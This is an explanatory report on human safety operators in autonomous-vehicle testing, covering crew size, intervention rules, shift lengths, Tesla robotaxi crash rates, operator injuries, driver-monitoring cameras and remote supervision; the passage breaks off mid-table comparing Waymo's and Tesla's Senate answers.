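A second person can take notes, look for hazards and notice when the operator has stopped watching. Noticing a lapse may be the most valuable of these, because a long lapse leaves much more time to speak up than a sudden hazard does. In a car travelling at 35 mph towards a hazard 40 metres ahead, the operator has about 1.7 seconds before having to brake fully, and a warning that takes a second to say and understand leaves only 0.7 seconds. The Tempe operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so a colleague beside her would have had many chances to object.

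But the colleague might not have objected. At Waymo, the second person sat to one side, facing forward, and couldn't see the operator's face clearly. In discussions with staff, Favaro and colleagues also found that operators took pride in not seeming tired and were reluctant to report colleagues they felt close to. Operators timed extra breaks to suit each other, and some paid less attention to their own tiredness because they assumed their partner would point it out. A second person whose only job is to watch the first also has a dull monitoring task.

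Favaro and colleagues give no figures for these problems, and Waymo saves money when one person can do the job. But they conclude only that a second person isn't enough without other protections. That is consistent with the Asiana crash, in which none of the three pilots noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

Under Waymo's framework, new operators start in pairs. They can work alone only after an assessment, and only on certain software releases. Linking crew size to the software makes sense, but smoother driving alone is a poor reason for a smaller crew, because it leaves the operator with less to do. For this reason, Favaro and colleagues question guidance that allows less specialised training for operators of more mature prototypes.

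If the vehicle has a crew of two, the one who isn't supervising should keep the log. A lone operator can press a single button to mark an event and describe it after parking, so simpler note-taking was a poor reason for Uber to remove the second person.

Waymo uses small tasks to keep operators alert. Operators may comment aloud on the driving. If they haven't interacted with the car for a while, it may prompt them with a question about the driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they don't answer, they may get another question, and if they miss that one too, support staff may check on them. Operators can ignore any question if they need to focus on the road.

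These questions concern the road, but an operator can answer one without noticing that the car hasn't braked. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of such tasks are short-lived, and they publish no figures on whether operators who answer questions catch more failures. In Parasuraman's flight simulator, having other tasks to do made people worse at monitoring, so a company should test these tasks on a closed course before relying on them.

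### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

A supervisor must also be able to reach the controls. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 using about a dozen Model Ys with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, describes the observer as a trained safety monitor in the passenger seat, ready to intervene.

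A standard Model Y has no pedals on the passenger side, and a passenger can reach the steering wheel only at an awkward angle. A stop button would help in some emergencies, but it wouldn't let the monitor steer around a cyclist. The consortium defines an in-vehicle test driver as someone who can use the car's brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector. A monitor without pedals doesn't meet this definition, and J3018 covers only vehicles with such a test driver on board.

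Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between their launch and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Two caused minor injuries. Jacobs counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles from July to November 2025, or about one per 55,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000 miles.

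The news site Electrek later estimated one crash per 57,000 miles over about 800,000 paid miles, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. That rate is probably too high because it counts some crashes that happened when the cars had no passengers, but not the miles driven on empty trips.

Jacobs compares Tesla's rate with an average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But companies have to report many incidents to NHTSA that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. Tesla's list includes a collision with an animal and one with a stationary object in a car park. Researchers at IIHS, a US road safety institute, examined 736 crashes that several companies had reported and judged only 22 percent serious enough for a reasonable person to have told the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's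 driverless cars crash less often than people*.

If the same share applied to Tesla's nine crashes, about two would count, or one per 250,000 miles. That is still twice the human rate for police-reported crashes, but chance could easily explain a difference based on two crashes.

With trained operators on board, Waymo's cars had 17 contacts in the 6.1 million miles that Schwall and colleagues analysed, or one per 359,000 miles. Tesla's rate was about six times as high. Both companies' counts include minor bumps, so a difference in reporting is less likely to explain the gap. But Waymo was testing a more established service around Phoenix, so the gap doesn't show that where the monitor sat caused any crashes.

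To find out whether the supervisor's seat matters, Tesla would have to compare similar trips that use the same software but put the supervisor in different seats. Jacobs reports that Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have human drivers because of state rules. Crash and mileage figures for both services would be a start, though the services run on different roads.

Cars can still crash with a safety monitor behind the wheel. In two of Tesla's Austin robotaxi crashes, the monitor was in that seat while a remote driver controlled the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One car went up a kerb and hit a metal fence after the monitor had asked for help. The other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. When two people can control the same car, each needs to know who is driving and when the other may overrule them.

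The most recent analysis of the data is no more encouraging. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous commentator critical of Tesla, finds that the service's crashes have risen faster than its mileage.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. The car has no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), so nobody inside can take over in the usual way.

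### Hands, feet and when to step in

An operator in the driver's seat can steer or brake sooner by keeping their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. If lifting a foot from the floor takes half a second, a car at 45 mph covers another 10 metres before the brakes come on.

Hovering a foot near the pedals is tiring, and the operator can press one by accident. Favaro and colleagues give the example of an operator who taps the accelerator as the car hits a pothole, which switches the automated system off. If the operator misses the alert that the system is off, nobody is driving. Waymo's framework therefore includes a second alert if the operator doesn't seem to have noticed the change, and a message to support staff if the operator still doesn't respond. Engineers could also require a firmer press to switch the system off, but that might delay a takeover in an emergency.

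Operators need a clear rule for when to intervene, because safety and data collection can conflict. Engineers may learn more about a failure if it continues, but the operator can usually prevent harm more easily by ending it early.

An operator who waits slightly too long to brake can fail to prevent a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph fails to brake for a stationary vehicle. With the grip measured at Tempe, full braking can stop the car in about 14 metres. If the operator starts braking only 10 metres from the vehicle, the car hits it at about 18 mph.

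A company can avoid much of this conflict by simulating what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, as Waymo did. A mistake in a simulation does far less harm than one on the road. Engineers who need to see the real failure can stage it on a closed course.

A sensible rule is for the operator to let the car continue when it is clumsy but harmless, such as when it starts slowly at a green light, but to intervene early when it might hit someone. Intervening early also lets the operator brake more gently, which makes the car less likely to be hit from behind.

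Companies should also be careful about how they count interventions. The consortium avoids the word "disengagement" because people use it for planned stops and rest breaks as well as failures. If managers treat a low total as a sign of progress, operators have a reason to delay intervening. Judging operators by whether they intervened in time is fairer than judging them by how often they did.

### Choosing and training operators

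The consortium wants applicants to have at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violations in the past three years. They should also pass a drug test, a criminal background check and a driving assessment. The company uses interviews and questionnaires to look for people who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it.

These checks can screen out reckless drivers, but the guide gives no evidence that they identify people who will stay attentive when little is happening. The Tempe operator had earned a bonus for professionalism. A probationary period with regular monitoring of where the person looks is probably a better test of attentiveness.

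Training begins with manual driving. Trainees learn about stopping distances and practise evasive manoeuvres on a closed course, then drive in and around the area where the company tests its vehicles. They learn to anticipate hazards there, such as a driver edging out of a side street, before they have to judge how the software handles them.

Trainees then return to the closed course and supervise the automated car while actors make scripted movements, such as stepping off a kerb. The trainers already know how the car will respond, so trainees can learn its normal behaviour. After that, the trainers introduce faults and situations that the system can't handle. Someone who went through these stages in the opposite order might recognise dramatic failures but not know when ordinary braking was late.

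Simulators are useful for practicing dangerous situations, although they don't fully reproduce the feel of driving. Trainees must pass written and closed-course tests before they supervise a car on public roads, where an experienced person watches them at first. Passing these tests doesn't show how trainees will respond after weeks of uneventful driving.

A short lesson on a system's limits doesn't keep people attentive, either. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who hadn't helped develop its self-driving system supervise it on motorways after two hours of training. They weren't professional operators, but they knew that the system was experimental and that the company was monitoring them. According to Favaro and colleagues, some still fell asleep and others used personal devices extensively. By the end, every participant had been clearly inattentive.

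Operators also need to know the software's current weak points. The consortium recommends briefing crews at least daily on what has changed since their last test, the system's known limitations, the route and the weather. "May brake late for cyclists coming from the right after dark" is more useful than "cyclist detection improved". SAE International makes a manager responsible for explaining updates that affect how the car performs. It also calls for a qualified person to assess the risk before anyone adjusts the software during testing, because a change could make the morning's briefing wrong.

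A briefing may be enough for a small update. If the new version brakes at a different point or hands over control differently, operators should practise with it on a closed course before returning to public roads. The consortium also wants regular written tests on the current hardware and software, and retraining for anyone who has been away for a long time.

Test drivers can now earn an individual qualification under SAE's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July. Certified examiners test applicants' skills. This may help employers compare candidates, but a general certificate can't show that someone knows the weaknesses of a recent software release.

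### How long to work

Shift limits vary widely. The limits below for other transport jobs are US rules, as the consortium listed them in 2019.

| People | Limit |
|---|---|
| Safety operators, under the consortium's guide | 15-minute break every 2 hours of automated driving; the company sets the maximum hours |
| Uber's operators at the time of the Tempe crash | Up to 10 hours in the driver's seat; a break after 4.5 |
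| Uber's operators from December 2018 | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat; a break after 2 |
| Operators under Waymo's framework | No fixed number of hours; extra breaks when they feel or look tired |
| Pilots | 8 or 9 hours of flying |
| Air traffic controllers | 10 hours |
| Lorry drivers | 11 hours of driving |
| Train crews | 12 hours in any 24 |

The consortium acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety operators. The limits for other transport workers are useful as a maximum, but most of those workers do more than watch, such as lorry drivers, who steer constantly.

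Watching an automated car can cause *passive fatigue*, which is tiredness from having too little to do. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) based its experiment design on earlier studies suggesting that signs of this fatigue could appear within 15 minutes. A test-track study that recorded brain activity, *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), found that automated driving made fatigue worse.

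Google's early trial also suggests that people become less careful during longer drives. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66 percent of drives longer than 30 minutes, but only 11 percent of those under 15 minutes. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a longer drive also gives people more time to do something incautious. If the short drives averaged ten minutes and people lapsed at a constant rate, 66 percent of drives lasting about an hour and a half would include a lapse. Unless the long drives were typically that long, people probably did become less careful as they went on.

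These findings and the laboratory studies of vigilance both support keeping each period in the driver's seat well under two hours, though nobody has established the best length for safety operators.

Waymo's framework is also meant to catch tiredness that a fixed timetable would miss. Operators rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume supervising. A rating of 6 (some signs of sleepiness) or higher prompts them to consider an extra break and then rate themselves again. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use the ratings to judge performance, because operators would then have a reason to hide their sleepiness. Employers can give tired operators work away from the road, without punishing them for admitting they are tired.

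When start times have to change, the framework recommends moving them later instead of earlier. Someone might start at 9 a.m. one day, 11 a.m. the next and 1 p.m. on the third, with extra time off before returning to an early start.

Waymo's operators are employed by contractors, and the framework leaves many decisions about shifts and breaks to those contractors. It therefore shows what Waymo recommends, not necessarily what every operator gets. Favaro and colleagues say that most research on these measures concerns other kinds of work and that the measures need further testing.

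### A sample shift

This plan is for two trained operators, A and B, testing an unfamiliar software release by day.

| Time | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:45 | Sleepiness ratings, vehicle checks, briefing | A tired operator can do other work before anyone depends on them |
| 9:45–10:50 | A supervises for 30 minutes; they park and swap; B supervises for 30 | Attention may fade within half an hour |
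| 10:50–11:05 | Break outside the car | Both people have been watching the road |
| 11:05–12:10 | A and B each supervise for 30 minutes | Same as before |
| 12:10–1:00 | Lunch | Rest away from the car |
| 1:00–1:30 | Each drives by hand for about 15 minutes | Keeps up driving skill and breaks the monotony |
| 1:30–2:35 | A and B each supervise for 30 minutes | Same as before |
| 2:35–2:50 | Break outside the car | Afternoon sleepiness is common |
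| 2:50–3:55 | A and B each supervise for 30 minutes | Keeps each person's total to two hours |
| 3:55–5:00 | Return to the depot, finish the log, debrief | Nobody has to write detailed notes while supervising |

The crew member who isn't supervising takes brief notes and calls out hazards, so swapping seats is less restful than leaving the car. The plan therefore includes breaks as well as swaps. Either person can ask for an extra break at any time.

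The plan is expensive because two people work for eight hours while the car drives itself for only four hours. A company could try longer turns if its own records showed no increase in long glances away from the road or late responses. It should schedule fewer hours of supervision at night, when people are sleepier and hazards are harder to see.

### Injuries to operators

Operators can get hurt even when the car doesn't crash. In August 2026 TechCrunch analysed workplace injury records companies submitted to OSHA for 2024 and 2025. It found 16 cases at Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, and up to eight at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Sudden braking or swerving caused most of the injuries, which included whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. In one case, a moving steering wheel bent the operator's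 hand.

According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, eleven of the Transdev injuries happened in 2025, which leaves five for 2024. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that TechCrunch linked the increase to companies expanding into new cities and driving more test miles. The increase therefore doesn't show that testing became more dangerous per mile, and with numbers this small, chance could also account for much of it. Comparing the companies' safety would require knowing how many hours each company's operators worked.

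Other drivers cause some injuries too. In May 2024 a speeding car hit a Waymo vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles motorway, and the Waymo's test driver went to a medical facility with back pain, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*.

Unnecessary hard braking is more directly within the companies' control. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something. This also endangers people outside the car. Zoox recalled software in 258 vehicles after two of its test cars braked unexpectedly and motorcycles hit them from behind, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Both cars were of a type that always carries a safety driver. An operator can do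 little about this, because the car may have slowed sharply before they can respond.

Companies should treat an operator's complaint of a sore neck after a hard stop as a safety report, even if nothing touched the car, because the same fault could injure a motorcyclist riding behind.

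## Checking that operators are paying attention

Careful selection, training and short shifts make inattention less likely, but they don't show whether an operator is watching the road at a given moment. A *driver monitoring system* estimates this, usually with a small camera facing the operator and software that sounds an alert when the operator seems to have stopped looking.

### From camera image to alert

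Most systems light the driver's face with infrared, which people can't see, so the camera also works at night. Many times a second, the software finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes. The positions of these points give the *head pose*, the direction the head is turned. The software then estimates *gaze*, the direction the person is looking, from the head pose and the position of the pupils. It also measures the gap between the eyelids.

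Monitoring systems apply rules and timers to these measurements to judge whether the operator is paying attention. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), from the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, counts a single look away of three to four seconds as a long distraction. Shorter glances count as distraction once they add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Closing the eyes for one or two seconds indicates a *microsleep*, and closing them for three seconds or more indicates sleep. The car should then sound a chime or vibrate, and show a visual warning. If the driver doesn't look up within three seconds of a distraction warning, the car can treat them as unresponsive and bring itself to a stop.

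The protocol separates "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. Lizard movements are harder to detect. A system that tracks only the head will miss an operator who faces forward while reading a phone held against the top of the steering wheel.

Even good gaze tracking is approximate. An error of three degrees shifts the estimated gaze point by about a metre at a distance of 20 metres. That is accurate enough to tell whether the operator is looking at the road or at their lap, but may not be enough to tell whether they are looking at a pedestrian or at the parked car beside the pedestrian.

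Monitoring cameras can also have trouble with some faces and accessories. Euro NCAP accepts that a system may fail when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, provided that the car tells the driver so within ten seconds. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a UK government agency, describes a product whose manual excludes people with one eye, white eyebrows or wrinkles around the eyebrows. A test company should therefore try its system on every operator, with their own glasses, and stop automated driving whenever the camera loses track of the operator's face.

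### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A camera can't detect what an operator is thinking about, which is the most important thing it misses. Someone planning dinner may still look straight ahead, and drivers on a Swedish test track hit an obstacle they were looking at.

Researchers have looked for signs of mental distraction in drivers' eye movements. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) had 29 people drive in a simulator, sometimes while adding two-digit numbers aloud. Participants looked at the centre of the road 73.3 percent of the time on drives with sums and 76.1 percent on drives without them. But each figure had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so the two conditions overlapped almost completely. If the values follow bell curves, a single cut-off would classify about 54 percent of drives correctly, barely better than the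 50 percent expected by chance. A system that learned each person's usual pattern might do better.

Adaptive cruise control raised the measure from 71.9 to 75.8 percent, a larger change than the sums produced. The pattern also reversed within a drive, as people's gaze narrowed while they worked out a sum and spread out between sums. A system that detects inattention by looking for a wandering gaze would therefore have missed the periods when people were calculating.

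### Steering sensors and railway devices

Older monitoring systems in cars check the driver's hands instead of the eyes. A torque sensor measures the slight twisting force that hands put on the steering wheel. Drivers have fooled these sensors by hanging weights on the wheel, and even when a driver's hands are on the wheel, the sensor can't detect where the driver is looking. Some cars also use the driver's steering corrections to detect drowsiness, but this doesn't work when the car is steering itself.

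Railways have dealt with the problem for much longer. A *dead-man's pedal* brakes the train unless the driver keeps it pressed, but it doesn't work if the driver collapses and their body holds it down. In 2003, a driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, near Sydney, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six passengers. A guard on board could have applied the brakes but didn't.

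An *alerter* turns on a light or buzzer if a train driver hasn't touched the controls for a while, and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond. On US locomotives, the interval in seconds is roughly 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph. The same formula would give the operator of a test car 53 seconds at 45 mph, so an alerter could miss a lapse as short as the last glance at the console in Tempe, which took about five seconds.

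Prompting operators more often would also lead them to respond without thinking. British train drivers have to press a button to cancel a horn that warns them of a caution or stop signal, and some have pressed it out of habit and then passed a red signal.

A habitual response to a prompt is weak evidence that an operator is paying attention. If an operator is inattentive 3 percent of the time, answers 99 percent of prompts when attentive, and answers 90 percent out of habit when inattentive, an answer lowers the chance that they are inattentive only from 3 to 2.7 percent. A missed prompt raises it to about 24 percent. Alerters are therefore better at detecting someone who has collapsed or fallen deeply asleep than someone who is daydreaming. Questions about the road, like Waymo's, are harder to answer by reflex.

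### What ratings and regulations require

A test company can use the rules for ordinary cars as a minimum. The entries below, except for the Euro NCAP figures, follow Deans and colleagues' account of the rules in mid-2025.

| Rule or rating | First warning | If the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, from 2026 | After 3 to 4 seconds looking away, or 10 seconds of glances within 30 | Points for a car that stops itself |
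| EU distraction rule | After 3.5 seconds looking down at 50 km/h or more; 6 seconds from 20 km/h | Warning continues |
| UN Regulation 171, for driver assistance | After 5 seconds looking away | Stronger warning at 8 seconds, order to take control at 13, car responds on its own at about 18 |
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | When the system has fewer than two signs of availability, such as a blink or head movement, from the last 30 seconds | Request to take over within 15 seconds |

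The EU rule has covered new models since July 2024 and was due to cover all new vehicles from July 2026. Great Britain had no equivalent requirement when Deans and colleagues wrote.

These limits are too lenient for a prototype in city traffic. At 45 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in the five seconds before the first eye warning under Regulation 171. Regulation 157 requires a check only that someone is available to drive, so it suits someone who may be asked to take over, but is not enough for a safety operator. The EU rule lets drivers switch the warnings off for the rest of a journey, and Euro NCAP lets some cars suppress distraction warnings once the driver has acknowledged the first. A test company should disable both options.

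A monitoring system using Euro NCAP's thresholds would probably have warned the Tempe operator long before the crash, because she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or about 10 seconds in every 30. But a warning three or four seconds into her last glance would have come only two or three seconds before impact, which is probably too late for a startled person to look up, recognise the danger and stop.

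The car can also compensate for a lapse in attention. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that bring forward their collision warning or emergency braking by at least 0.2 seconds when the driver looks away, which provides about four metres of extra distance at 45 mph. The change must take effect within a second of the driver looking away, well before any distraction warning.

### How accurate the systems are

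Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests target detection rates for manufacturers, though these aren't pass marks. Systems should detect 80 percent of long looks at things like the footwell, 60 percent of phone use and 40 percent of cases of drowsiness or sleep. They should give no more than about one false distraction alert in 20 hours.

Published research often gives much higher figures. Deans and colleagues cite a review in which camera systems detected drowsiness with accuracies between 72 and 99.6 percent. Most of these results came from laboratories, and many involved people pretending to yawn. High accuracy can also mean little when inattention is rare, because a system that never sounds an alert is 97 percent accurate if operators are attentive 97 percent of the time.

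Euro NCAP's distraction figures come from test drivers acting out scripted glances. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the driver looks at a chosen spot for up to five seconds while the laboratory times the warning. Real lapses are less uniform, so detection on the road may be worse.

The guidance suggests measuring false alerts over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving. That is enough to test distraction alerts but too little to test sleep alerts, for which the target is one false alert in 200 hours. A manufacturer that recorded no false sleep alerts in 200 hours could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below one in 67 hours.

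### When lapses are rare

An alert is more likely to be false when the operator rarely lapses. The share of alerts that are genuine is

genuine share = (lapses per hour × detection rate) ÷ (lapses per hour × detection rate + false alerts per hour)

The table applies Euro NCAP's suggested figures for long distractions (80 percent detection and 0.05 false alerts an hour) to 1,000 hours of supervision. The lapse rates are invented.

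| Real lapses | Caught | Missed | False alerts | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one an hour) | 800 | 200 | 50 | 94% |
| 100 (one every 10 hours) | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62% |
| 10 (one every 100 hours) | 8 | 2 | 50 | 14% |

With the same camera, 94 percent of alerts about a careless operator are correct, but 86 percent of alerts about a careful operator are false. A company that disciplined operators without checking the alerts would punish its careful operators mostly for the camera's errors.

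Reviewing the alerts takes little time, however. In the last row, the system produces 58 alerts in 1,000 hours, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would finish in less than an hour. False alerts are a bigger problem in the car, where an operator who learns that most alerts are false may start ignoring them. With ten times as many false alerts, fewer than 2 percent of all alerts would be genuine.

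A "genuine" lapse here means that the person looked away for longer than the limit, whether or not anything dangerous was happening. A two-second glance away doesn't count as a lapse, even if the person misses a pedestrian stepping out.

### Comparing the operator's gaze with the road

A more ambitious approach is to check whether the operator has seen what matters. Gerling Konrad and colleagues attempted this in their Sydney study of safety drivers. They gave full weight to vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected if these lay within a narrow band around the direction the operator's head was facing, and half weight if they lay just outside it.

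The method rated none of the seven operators as having low attention at the junction on the first lap, four on the second and three on the third. Two operators never received a low rating. This fits growing complacency, but the sample is small and the study had no separate measure of attention to check the ratings against.

A more basic weakness for testing prototypes is that the method relies on the car's own detection of pedestrians and vehicles. If the car misses a pedestrian, which is when the operator matters most, the method can't check whether the operator saw that person. The method also considered only objects within 15 metres ahead, which a car covers in 1.3 seconds at 25 mph. A test company could reduce the first problem by running better detection software on the recordings afterwards.

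Later research applies the same idea to live warnings. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) proposes warning drivers only about pedestrians they haven't looked at, which should reduce unnecessary alerts. But *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) notes that most work still assigns gaze to broad zones, and that identifying the object a driver is looking at has been studied little.

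### Alerts with a mathematical guarantee

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a system that collects data from eye-tracking glasses, a smartwatch and the car. A neural network predicts whether the driver would respond to a takeover request (with 96 percent accuracy), how quickly (93 percent) and how well (83 percent). The system then classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a controller chooses which alerts to give and whether to slow the car.

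With two kinds of alert and two speeds, there are about 280 trillion possible controllers. A search program looks for those with the best trade-offs between risk, annoyance and progress, using a mathematical model to calculate each controller's expected results over a four-hour drive.

The guarantee applies to the model, which may not match the driver. Each change in attention has an average rate, and the chance that it happens within time t is

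1 − e^(−rate × t)

If attentive drivers stop paying attention after 10 minutes on average, 26 percent will have done so within three minutes. If the true average is five minutes, the figure is 45 percent, and a controller set to 10 minutes will miscalculate the risk even if its mathematics is correct. The formula also gives an attentive driver the same chance of losing attention after one minute as after an hour, which conflicts with the evidence on vigilance. Engineers could add time on watch to the model, but they would need data to set the rates.

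Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) later built the neural network's errors into the calculation in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, so the controller can act more cautiously when a prediction fails reliability checks. They tested this version in simulation. Both versions are aimed at Level 3 cars, and the 2021 paper considers the network accurate enough because such a car can stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. A prototype that fails to detect a pedestrian has no such fallback. The 2021 paper leaves professional test drivers for future work.

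### Planting test events

Airports test screeners' attention directly with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to report the item and then learns that it was a test. Managers get a record of how many planted threats each screener catches. Screeners also see threats more often, which may counter the tendency to miss rare ones.

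Baggage screeners can be tested with false threats because a false threat does almost no harm. The belt stops, the screener presses a button and the queue waits a few seconds. Simulating a failure in a moving car is more dangerous, because the right response is to brake or steer, which a driver behind may not expect.

A company could run a milder test by removing a real cyclist from the operator's display while the driving system still tracks the cyclist. The operator would say "cyclist not shown" and carry on. But if the cyclist disappeared because the system had lost track of them, the operator should be ready to take over at once. Repeated tests could teach operators to assume that a missing cyclist is just another test. Planted events on public roads should therefore avoid anything that might signal a real failure, but this limits how well they can show whether operators would notice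 one.

Realistic faults should be staged on a closed course, as they are in operators' training. Operators can also sit in a parked car or an office and watch recordings of real drives, some with failures added, pressing a pedal when they would have intervened.

Operators can also be tested on ordinary traffic, without planted events. After a shift, software could find every cyclist the car passed and check whether the operator looked toward each one. A glance wouldn't prove that the operator would have braked, but a steady fall in the share of cyclists they look at would be a useful early sign of complacency.

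### After an alert

The first alert should go to the operator, because nobody else can respond quickly enough. If the operator doesn't look up, the alert can get louder and the car can slow gently. A second crew member should hear it too. Repeated alerts within a few minutes are a reason to park and swap seats or end the shift, even if each lapse was short.

A remote supervisor can call the crew but usually can't prevent the immediate danger. Asking that person to watch live video from many cars would only give someone else a dull monitoring task. Sending them short clips of confirmed or repeated lapses is better.

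Some commercial systems already use human reviewers. Deans and colleagues describe one called Guardian. It sends footage to trained analysts, who notify the fleet's manager if they confirm that a driver is fatigued. Its maker claims 93 percent fewer fatigue events and 68 percent less distracted driving, but doesn't explain how it calculated these figures. Detected events could also fall because drivers have learned to avoid detection. The fleet operators and suppliers interviewed for the review thought that immediate warnings combined with follow-up by managers worked best, but they had no firm evidence.

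Alerts alone are a poor measure of attention because they leave out whatever the camera missed. Reviewers should also look at footage of random moments from every operator's shifts. Uber had recordings of the Tempe operator but rarely reviewed such footage. If an operator looks down 34 percent of the time, ten random moments have a 98 percent chance of including at least one look down, and will include three or four on average. One look down might be a check of the speedometer, but four would justify watching the whole drive.

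How a company responds to a confirmed lapse affects what it will learn later. Holding a phone is a choice, and discipline is reasonable once a person has checked the footage. Drifting attention late in a shift is a predictable result of the job, so a break, coaching or a shorter turn is more useful. If the company punishes both, operators have good reason to wear dark glasses, keep their heads still while their eyes wander, or not report a lapse that the camera missed. Aviation's protection for people who promptly report unintentional errors is a good model.

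Continuous filming at work is also intrusive. EU rules forbid mandatory monitoring systems from identifying the driver and require them to keep data within a closed loop, which Deans and colleagues take to mean inside the vehicle. A separate fleet system may use the same camera if it complies with data protection law. A test company could keep only the seconds around each alert and the random samples, delete them on a fixed date unless an incident is under investigation, and tell operators who can watch them. It should also keep the footage away from managers looking for unrelated faults, such as yawning or complaining about the route.

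## Supervising vehicles from a remote centre

Many companies want to eventually take the operator out of the car and rely on people at a remote centre, who see the road on screens. These people may answer a vehicle's occasional requests for advice, drive it over a data link or watch it all the time. Only someone who is already watching can catch a failure that the vehicle hasn't detected, and even that person has less information than an operator in the driver's seat.

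### What changes outside the vehicle

Video takes time to reach the centre, and a command takes time to get back. If each takes a quarter of a second, a car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres during the delay, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. With the braking measured at Tempe, an operator on board at that speed has 0.9 seconds to start braking in order to stop for a hazard noticed 40 metres ahead, and a remote operator would have 0.4 seconds. At 25 mph the same delay cuts the time from 3.0 seconds to 2.5, so it matters much less.

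Remote staff see only what the cameras capture, which may not include a cyclist close beside the car. Mud on a lens could block the camera view for both the software and the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Remote staff also cannot feel the car brake late or a wheel climb the kerb, which an operator on board would notice without looking.

If the data link fails, a remote supervisor can't intervene, so the vehicle has to reach a safe place by itself. A prototype that can't yet do this reliably still needs someone on board. A remote supervisor may also be responsible for several vehicles, and while helping one is unavailable to the others.

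### Advising, driving and watching

| Remote work | How the person learns of a problem | Who drives | Can the person prevent an imminent collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The vehicle sends a request | The automated system | No |
| Remote driving | The vehicle or someone on board requests help, or the person is already driving | The remote driver | Only if already in control, and with a short delay |
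| Continuous remote watching | The person sees it on live video | The automated system, until the person intervenes | Sometimes, if watching one vehicle closely at low speed |

Remote assistance works only if the vehicle stays safe while it waits for an answer. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, makes this a safety requirement, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A remote assistant can tell a lorry how to get round an unusual road closure, but can't help if the lorry's software hasn't detected a pedestrian.

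A remote driver can free a stuck vehicle, but one who connects only after the vehicle has stopped cannot help if something fails while it is moving at speed.

Continuous watching is the most similar to the safety operator's job. It has the same problem of fading attention, and it adds delay. A company that wants to use it in place of an operator on board should give each person only one vehicle, keep speeds low, and stage failures over the real data link to see how many the person catches.

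Software can do some of the monitoring. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe an onboard monitor that checks whether a safety zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles and transfers responsibility in stages to an operator at a command centre. They tested it in a laboratory and on a test field, using a parcel-delivery case. The operator no longer has to spot every problem, but the design assumes a fast network with little delay, and the monitor can still miss an obstacle.

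### What Waymo and Tesla told the Senate

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Waymo and Tesla gave very different accounts of what their staff are allowed to do.

| | Waymo, 17 February 2026 | Tesla, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | About 70 worldwide | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines; about half the staff are abroad | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California |
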